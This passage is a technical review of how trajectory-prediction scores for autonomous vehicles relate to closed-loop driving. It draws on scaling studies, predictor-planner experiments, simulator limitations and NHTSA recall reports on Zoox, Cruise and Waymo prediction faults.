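Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* provides the best evidence that prediction scores and driving can improve together. The researchers trained 84 versions of one model, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of manual driving. Each version used 5 seconds of history to predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users. The likelihood score, minADE and probability-weighted ADE all improved as the researchers used more computation for training and chose the best model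 size for each amount of computation.

A larger model can improve every score at once, despite the conflict between average error and correct spread, because it can place the centre of its forecast more accurately and rule out manoeuvres that the context makes unlikely. The best design still differed slightly between scores, and at small budgets the models with the best minADE tended to be smaller than those with the best likelihood.

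To test driving, the researchers briefly trained the models further to follow a route and control the vehicle. In each 30-second simulation, some of the surrounding traffic replayed recordings and some reacted to the vehicle. The model sampled 128 plans ten times a second. Each time, the plan closest on average to the others was selected, after an adjustment for progress, and the vehicle followed its first tenth of a second. A scenario counted as a failure if the vehicle collided or progressed much more or less than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training compute increased.

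The comparison is unusually well controlled because the versions share the same basic architecture and training method. The researchers also tuned the progress adjustment so that all versions drove about equally assertively, which prevented any version from doing well just by driving more cautiously.

However, these models planned the vehicle's own path, so the experiment did not test how forecasts of other drivers affect a separate planner. The failure count also includes departures from human driving as well as collisions. A model trained to imitate humans should make fewer such departures as it improves, so the count could fall even if collisions do not.

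Another limitation is that the vehicle chose the sampled plan closest to the others, without weighing the harm of a collision. If 95% of the sampled plans kept going at the junction and 5% slowed down, it would normally choose one that kept going.

The study is good evidence that when a developer enlarges one model, better open-loop scores will bring better driving. It is weaker evidence for choosing between models with different designs. The researchers make a similar distinction, noting that earlier studies that found little connection between scores and driving compared models with different architectures, sizes and training objectives.

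### Separate predictors and planners

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) connected eight predictors to two planners in SUMMIT, a simulator of dense urban traffic, and ran 50 scenarios per predictor in each experiment. The simpler planner, RVO, treats the predicted motion as certain. DESPOT accounts for uncertainty and for how nearby road users may react. The driving rating combined safety, speed and smoothness. The safety measure counted coming within 1 metre of another road user as a collision, because the vehicle rarely hit anything when it used DESPOT.

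The researchers first measured ADE on recordings from the same simulator, so a difference between real and simulated traffic cannot explain the results. They found no significant correlation between ADE and driving performance with either planner. With DESPOT, larger errors went with slightly better driving. MinADE was a better indicator of driving performance, but its correlation was not significant with RVO, and with DESPOT larger errors still went with better driving.

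Tran and colleagues then measured ADE while the vehicle was driving with each predictor. ADE measured this way correlated strongly with driving performance. Compared with ADE on recordings, it improved the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, by 0.77 with RVO and 1.16 with DESPOT. They conclude that tests on recordings miss the vehicle's effect on nearby road users. For example, a predictor that makes the vehicle hesitate may encourage other drivers to go first, which changes the traffic the predictor then has to predict.

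Good driving could also lower the prediction error measured during a drive, which would explain part of the correlation. A vehicle that drives smoothly may cause fewer sudden reactions from nearby road users, which makes them easier to predict. An evaluator has to run the vehicle to measure this error, so using it in place of closed-loop testing would save little effort.

Some of the disagreement had nothing to do with accuracy. Tran and colleagues slowed the simulator down to give the predictors and DESPOT more time. These are four of the results, where a higher rating is better:

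| Predictor | Time per prediction | Driving rating in real time | Rating with about 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| LSTM, a neural network | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT, a larger neural network | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |

When the car had to plan in real time, assuming constant velocity led to better driving than any learned predictor. The LSTM did better than constant velocity when more computing time was allowed. Accuracy scores don't account for computing time, but a forecast that takes a quarter of a second leaves the planner little time to compare alternatives. Computing times depend on the hardware and software, so the 2023 ranking may not apply to a current vehicle.

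Bouzidi and colleagues ran a later comparison in nuPlan, a simulator built from real driving logs. They selected scenes where the vehicle's path crossed or merged with another road user's, since most recorded driving involves little interaction. They connected MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, along with smaller versions of each, to the most-probable-path planner and the contingency planner. More accurate predictions did not always lead to better driving. In some cases, the vehicle drove as well or better with models that had up to 86% fewer parameters than the larger ones.

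This result seems to conflict with Waymo's, possibly because the two studies changed model size in different ways. Waymo adjusted model size and training data together as computing power increased, while Bouzidi and colleagues shrank existing designs and passed the smaller models' forecasts to separate planners. Bouzidi and colleagues also note that only 8 centimetres separated the top 20 entries on a Waymo leaderboard, a difference that would rarely change a planner's decision.

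They also stress that predictions should be consistent from one moment to the next. If the most probable manoeuvre keeps switching between "turn" and "continue", a planner that uses only that path may alternate between braking and accelerating. Prediction contests usually require only one forecast per scene, so they miss this fault. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak relationship between consistency and driving performance, but they used different planners and predictors, so how much consistency matters may depend on the combination.

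### Identical scores, different decisions

Wang's experiment avoids comparing predictors that differ in many ways. Wang started with one forecast of the whole scene, which paired each future for the autonomous vehicle with a future for the traffic. In one pair the vehicle goes and the other driver yields, and in another the vehicle waits and the other driver goes. Wang then broke these pairs by combining every learned future for the vehicle with every learned future for the traffic, including combinations in which both go.

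Breaking the pairs left each road user's own forecast unchanged, so all the per-vehicle scores stayed the same. It still affected the planner, which gives more weight to futures that match the plan it is considering. If the plan is to go, for example, the planner relies more on futures in which the vehicle goes. Across 12 trained models and 1,400 scenes from Argoverse 2, breaking the pairs changed 3.0% of the planner's choices, or 8.1% when the planner gave even more weight to matching futures.

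Per-vehicle scores can therefore miss a difference in the forecast that changes which plan is chosen. Most differences did not change the choice, though. With the stronger weighting, the estimated costs changed in 87.9% of comparisons, but the best-ranked plan usually stayed the same.

Wang did not find that either forecast led to better outcomes, because the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The test was also poorly suited to detecting a difference, because it compared each chosen plan with recorded traffic that could not react, and only 15 of the 1,400 scenes had complete recordings of every selected road user. The experiment shows that joint forecasts can affect a planner's choices, but not how much they improve safety.

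### Scoring the vehicle's own path

Many newer systems plan a vehicle's path directly from camera images, and researchers have often scored that path by its distance from the one a human drove. This task differs from predicting what other drivers will do, but it raises the same question of whether a smaller distance error means better driving.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for such systems. Among seven systems, UniAD had the smallest distance error, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst score in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the best driving score. The paper gives a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, but the figures it lists give −0.14. With only seven systems, neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

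A score that includes safety did much better. NAVSIM, another benchmark, checks a 4-second plan for collisions, leaving the road, near misses, comfort and progress. Among eight systems, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive score. An open-loop test can therefore be informative if it measures what matters for driving. But some agreement is unsurprising, since both scores are designed to penalise collisions and reward progress.

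One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision result and ranked third on NAVSIM, but only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which led to penalties for driving too slowly. Their own figures make this doubtful, because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, the two systems that moved ahead of it in closed-loop driving. The version of Bench2Drive used in this comparison also reports slow driving separately from the main score.

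The choice of scoring rules can change a score as much as a real difference between systems. Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under rules that penalise slow driving in the main score and 73.86 under rules that do not. Repeated runs of the same system can also differ by about 5 points. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for motorway roadworks, found that the closed-loop scores of two planners were too close to tell them apart. Its simulations could still show a trade-off between progress and safety, which a replay cannot show because the recording fixes how far the vehicle travels.

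Human ratings are another alternative to distance error. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,021 rare driving situations, including roadworks, debris and a flock of birds on the road. For the validation scenes, expert raters scored three possible 5-second paths from 0 to 10, and at least one path in each scene scored above 6. According to *NTR* (2026), the evaluator scores a new plan by finding the rated path closest to it after 3 and 5 seconds and giving the plan that path's rating, reduced if the plan strays too far from that path.

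Suppose a human driver steered around an obstacle, and raters gave that path a 9, stopping an 8 and driving straight on a 2. A plan to stop would score worse on average displacement error (ADE) because it differs from the recorded path, but its human rating would be about 8. Human ratings therefore handle situations with several acceptable actions better than ADE does. However, raters don't see how other drivers would have responded to each path, so a high rating is not direct evidence of safety.

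### How simulated traffic affects the result

The results of closed-loop tests depend on how other road users behave. Bouzidi and colleagues replayed recorded traffic so that every predictor faced the same behaviour. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) also replays recorded traffic, arguing that if the traffic reacted, the results would reflect the quality of the simulated drivers as well as that of the model.

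Replayed traffic is unrealistic because it does not react to the autonomous vehicle. If the vehicle slows down at the junction, a replayed car behind it keeps to its recorded path and may drive into it, and if the vehicle cuts in front of another car, that car does not brake or swerve. Wang and colleagues argue that replay therefore penalises aggressive driving too little and rewards defensive driving too much.

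Rahmani and colleagues report that popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically use recordings or simple rules for other vehicles. The rules let vehicles react and reproduce general traffic patterns, but they are poor at reproducing the variety of individual behaviour that a stochastic predictor is supposed to capture.

At the junction, this could reverse the result. In reality 5% of drivers turn, so the vehicle should slow down. If only 1% of simulated drivers turn, keeping speed has an expected cost of 1, against 2 for slowing, so a predictor that understates the chance of a turn would do better in the simulator. A simulator can therefore test a model's probabilities only if its drivers take each action about as often as real drivers do.

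Small tests can also miss rare events. In 50 visits to the junction, there is about an 8% chance that no car turns, in which case a vehicle that always keeps its speed would have a perfect record. Evaluators can add extra dangerous situations, but they then have to weight the results by how often those situations occur in real driving, or the test will reward too much caution.

*Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) reports that its researchers knew of no benchmark that tests predictions of several futures under repeated replanning without giving the model a route. They built their own test, but it too replays the surrounding traffic from recordings.

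### Scores that account for the planner

Another option is to keep open-loop tests but give more weight to errors that could affect the vehicle's plan. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) shows why this might help, using an example in which a vehicle meets another road user head-on. Two predictions have the same ADE, but one veers into the vehicle's path and the other veers away. The vehicle's planning cost was about four times as sensitive to the first prediction (0.90 versus 0.21).

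The metric multiplies each prediction error by a weight based on this sensitivity. In the example, the weights are 1.33 and 1, so the dangerous prediction's error becomes a third larger (the paper gives 25%). If another road user is too far away to affect the plan, the weighted error is almost the same as ordinary ADE.

Ivanovic and Pavone estimated a general planning cost from human driving in nuScenes so that their metric would not depend on a particular planner. Developers use different planners, and a test built around one can favour predictors that suit it. Poor driving may also result from the planner itself, so the test result may not transfer to another vehicle. Paths that minimised the estimated cost stayed close to the human ones, with an average maximum error of about 0.6 or 0.7 metres in each direction.

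This approach still requires choosing a cost function, though not a planner. The estimated cost function gave about 49 times as much weight to being close to another road user now as to the predicted closest distance. It also averaged the predicted distance over possible futures before converting it into a penalty. A 5% chance of a collision and a 95% chance of passing at 10 metres average to 9.5 metres, which looks safe. The metric could therefore miss the risk that determines what the vehicle should do at the junction. Ivanovic and Pavone also did not test whether predictors with better weighted scores made a vehicle drive better.

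The junction shows how serious the transfer problem can be. Suppose 5% of drivers turn, model A predicts 3% and model B predicts 8%. Planners with different costs for delay and collision slow down at different probabilities:

| Planner slows down above | Correct action | With model A | With model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Slow down | Slows down | Slows down | Tie |
| 4% | Slow down | Keeps speed | Slows down | B |
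| 6% | Keep speed | Keeps speed | Slows down | A |
| 10% | Keep speed | Keeps speed | Keeps speed | Tie |

Which model is better depends on the vehicle. Tran and colleagues' results suggest that real planners differ in similar ways. Scoring several predicted paths instead of one improved the correlation between prediction scores and driving performance by 0.70 for the RVO planner but by only 0.45 for the DESPOT planner.

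The true probability of 5% leads to the correct action in every row. The true forecast does the same for any planner that minimises expected cost, provided the other drivers' behaviour does not depend on the planner's choice. As with the ideal benchmark policies described earlier, the expected cost of such a planner is therefore a proper score but not a strictly proper one. No forecast gives a lower expected cost than the true one, but several wrong forecasts can tie with it, as two of the rows show. If a planner uses only the most probable path, a wrong forecast can give a lower expected cost than the true one.

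A manufacturer can reasonably choose a predictor by testing it with the planner it will use, because the result need not apply to other planners. The result is less useful to a manufacturer with a different planner. A public benchmark could reduce this problem by running every predictor with several planners and several penalties for delay and collision, and by reporting a strictly proper score for the forecasts themselves. If one predictor leads in all these comparisons, its advantage is more likely to carry over to another vehicle.

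## What recalls show about wrong predictions

A company that recalls self-driving software in the United States describes the fault in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In several of these reports, the company attributes a crash partly to a wrong prediction of what another road user would do. The reports are short company accounts, so they contain no displacement errors or predicted probabilities, but they usually describe what the other road user did and often what the software predicted.

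Recalls sometimes provide enough information to separate two kinds of prediction failure. One is a failure to represent driver uncertainty, where the other driver still had a choice and the model gave too little weight to the option the driver took. In the other, the software was wrong about how an object moves, even though its motion was already visible. Adding more manoeuvres to the forecast would not correct that error.

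### A car edging out of a driveway

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car in Las Vegas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), if a car crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane, and plan the robotaxi's path accordingly.

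Shepardson (2025) reports Zoox's account of the crash. The robotaxi slowed down and steered right, presumably to pass behind the car as it crossed. But the car stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi pass, and the robotaxi braked hard, but too late to avoid hitting the car. Nobody was injured.

The Zoox crash is the clearest case of software giving too little weight to a plausible manoeuvre. Zoox investigated and concluded that its software had been overconfident. A single wrong prediction would not normally prove this, since even well-calibrated predictions made with 95% confidence are wrong one time in 20.

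Some common scores would have missed the fault. Suppose that 70% of cars edging out of a driveway pull out and 30% stop, and that the two outcomes are 10 metres apart. These numbers are invented, but they allow a comparison between a correct forecast and an overconfident one:

| Score (lower is better) | Correct forecast (70/30) | Overconfident forecast (95/5) |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the most probable path | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
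| Probability-weighted average error | 4.2 m | 3.2 m |
| Error of the closest listed path | 0 m | 0 m |
| Brier-minFDE | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Energy score | 2.1 m | 2.7 m |
| Expected NLL | 0.61 | 0.93 |

The overconfident forecast has the lower weighted average error, and both forecasts have the same errors for the most probable path and the closest path. The overconfident forecast does worse on the other three scores, although its Brier-minFDE is only slightly worse. A calibration check on cars leaving driveways would show the problem most directly, because only 70% of the cars given a 95% chance of pulling out would do so.

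Zoox told NHTSA that the problem occurred only above 40 mph but did not explain why. Stopping distance is one possible reason. With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, a vehicle needs about 23 metres to stop from 40 mph and 13 metres from 30 mph. At a lower speed, the robotaxi might have had room to correct its plan and avoid a crash despite the same overconfident forecast. If so, comparing forecasts with recordings alone could reveal the wrong probabilities but not the speed at which they became dangerous. Simulated driving at several speeds could reveal both.

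Zoox paused its driverless vehicles, then resumed service two days later in areas with speeds below 40 mph. It identified the root cause on 11 April, tested new software in simulation and on cars with safety drivers, and updated the whole fleet by 17 April. The recall covered 270 vehicles. The report does not describe how the update changed the forecast. A model that always predicted that creeping cars would stop would have avoided this crash but could cause others, so replaying the crash would not fully test the update. Checking the new probabilities could take several hundred observations of creeping cars, which would be hard to collect on the road in six days.

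### A speeding car in a right-turn lane

In San Francisco on 3 June 2022, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, began a left turn across oncoming traffic. An oncoming car was doing about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the Cruise vehicle predicted that the oncoming car would turn right into its path, so it braked hard partway through the junction. The oncoming car instead left the turn lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the Cruise vehicle. Shepardson (2022) reports that two people were injured.

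This looks at first like another case of the predictor giving too little weight to a plausible manoeuvre. Although Cruise argued that the lane reasonably indicated a right turn, and the police report placed most of the fault on the other driver, drivers sometimes ignore lane markings, and this one was already speeding.

The decision to brake does not show what probability the software assigned to the other car going straight. Cruise told NHTSA that the vehicle had to choose between two risks and picked the one less likely to lead to a serious collision. Suppose a head-on crash is four times as bad as a hit to the rear side. If the vehicle stops, it is hit in the side if the other car goes straight. If it continues, it is hit head-on if the other car turns right. Stopping is then the better choice whenever the probability of a right turn is above 20%, so the vehicle could have braked even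 if its forecast put the probability of the other car going straight at almost 80%.

The software may also have predicted a turn that the oncoming car was going too fast to make. A car has to slow to about 7 metres per second, or 16 mph, to take a corner with a 10-metre radius without sliding or alarming its passengers. Slowing to that speed from 40 mph takes about 27 metres, even with firm braking of 5 metres per second squared. If the oncoming car was closer to the corner than that and had not begun to slow, a right turn was very unlikely, whatever the lane markings indicated. The report doesn't give the car's distance from the corner or its braking, so it is not possible to tell whether the software misjudged which way the driver would choose to go or predicted a turn the car could hardly make.

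An average over all traffic would almost certainly have hidden either fault, since Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. That count includes only the incident that led to a crash, so the software could have made the same wrong prediction many times when no other vehicle was close enough for the error to matter.

A better test would group all cars that approach a junction fast in a turn lane, whatever they do next, and score the predicted distributions with NLL. This would quickly expose a model that gave almost no probability to going straight. A separate check against braking and cornering limits could identify physically impossible turns without needing an example of a driver doing something else.

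After the crash, Cruise stopped its fleet from making left turns across traffic and reduced its operating area. It updated all 80 affected vehicles on 6 July and then gradually reintroduced the turns. The company wrote that the update improved prediction in several ways, including for conditions similar to those of the crash, and that the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. It did not publish the old or new probabilities.

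### An articulated bus and a towed pickup

On 23 March 2023, another Cruise vehicle ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a hinge. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains why. The vehicle detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop ahead of it, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane. When the bus slowed down, the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear section with it, so the vehicle began braking too late.

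The bus driver's decision to slow down may have been hard to predict, but the software's prediction was still wrong after the bus had begun to slow and its rear section was in view. The front of a bus cannot keep a steady speed while the rear attached to it slows down. The software modeled the bus's motion incorrectly, and giving more weight to different driver intentions would have been an indirect way to correct that.

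Ordinary average error could have exposed this fault. If a bus travelling at 8 metres per second slows by 2 metres per second every second, a constant-speed forecast puts it 9 metres too far ahead after 3 seconds. The right test scenes are hard to find, though, because the fault occurred only when the front section disappeared from view shortly before the bus slowed.

Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. Running the old and new releases on the same recordings of articulated buses might therefore have revealed the change. A simpler check would flag any forecast in which the front and rear sections move apart. Cruise updated the fleet two days after the crash and said the problem would not recur. The recall covered 300 vehicles.

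Waymo's case involved a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards through Phoenix on 11 December 2023. The tow truck was driving along a center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo vehicle approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody.

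In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo wrote that its software might have incorrectly predicted the motion of a towed pickup that stayed at an angle and did not follow directly behind the vehicle pulling it. This points to a wrong model of motion, because the pickup had no driver making choices and its angle was persistent.

The report does not give the path the software predicted for the pickup. The software may have predicted that the pickup would move in the direction it was facing, or that it would swing back behind the tow truck. It may also have predicted that the tow truck would turn, because the truck was in a turn lane. That would be a mistake about a driver's choice. Waymo's emphasis on the towing angle makes this last explanation less likely, but the report does not rule it out.

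Comparing the prediction with a constant-velocity forecast would have been a useful test. If the tow truck drove straight at a steady speed, extending the pickup's measured motion would have predicted the pickup's position well, whichever way it was facing. Such simple forecasts also beat learned models around emergency vehicles in *SIREN-Bench*. When a learned model's average error on an unusual vehicle is much larger than this baseline's, the likely cause is the model rather than driver uncertainty. Waymo released corrected software on 20 December and finished updating all 444 affected vehicles on 12 January 2024.

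### Braking for collisions that did not happen

A wrong prediction can also make a vehicle brake when it should keep going. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions by braking hard. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. Zoox issued a separate recall in March 2025, stating that its software "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision".

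In the chronology it gave NHTSA, Zoox connects this fault to a crash in San Francisco on 28 April 2024. A motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox test vehicle and crossed from the left side of its lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind. In a crash four days earlier, the vehicle had braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, but Zoox called that an unnecessary reaction and did not mention a wrong prediction. Zoox updated its test vehicles in July 2024 and its driverless robotaxis in November.

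In August 2024, Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles over a similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists three possible reasons for the unexpected braking: a wrong prediction of a road user close behind, less precise sensing at short range, or a mistaken response to something ahead. Cruise reported improvements to perception, prediction and planning, but did not say which causes led to which crashes.

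Neither recall shows whether the model overestimated the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre or miscalculated where the road user was already heading. Proper scores and calibration checks could help detect the first problem. An evaluator could collect every case in which the model gave a 20% chance that a motorcyclist would enter the space ahead of the vehicle, and count how often one did. These cases should come from recordings in which the vehicle did not brake in response, since braking changes what happens next. If the true chance was 1%, the model overestimated the danger. Best-of-K error would not reveal this as long as one of the predicted paths was harmless and accurate.

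The planner also needs to account for the risk of being hit from behind. In the earlier example of an oncoming car that might turn, slowing down was worthwhile above a 2% risk. If a motorcycle close behind made braking 15 times as harmful, slowing down would be worthwhile only above 30%. A forecast can therefore be accurate enough for one braking decision but not for another.

### What US reporting rules ask for

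NHTSA's recall form has fields for the defect, the safety risk, the cause, the remedy and a chronology. It has no field for the probabilities a model gave to different manoeuvres, or for its performance on similar scenes. Companies often omit even the cause. That field reads "NR", for "not reported", in the reports on Cruise's three recalls and Waymo's recall involving a towed pickup, although the defect descriptions give some explanation. Zoox completed the field for the Las Vegas crash.

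A separate NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but one of the four Zoox braking collisions fell outside this requirement. Wrong predictions that cause no crash are even less likely to become public, so these recalls cannot show how often predictors fail.

Whether a fault becomes a recall also depends on discussions with the regulator. NHTSA's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), Cruise's own version of its left-turn filing, records that the agency suggested a recall notice to inform the public. Zoox initially argued that neither of its braking problems was a safety defect, but filed its recall "in light of NHTSA's position".

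Several recalls in 2026 concerned hazards other than the behaviour of another driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) followed a Waymo vehicle's encounter with a flooded road, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers Zoox software that might not detect heavy smoke. Better forecasts of other drivers would not fix either fault.

For crashes that do involve prediction, company reports would be much more informative if they included the main futures the software predicted, the probability of each, and when the vehicle committed to its plan. For Cruise's left-turn crash, those details would show whether the software had given almost no probability to the other car going straight, or had allowed for it and still rated braking as safer.
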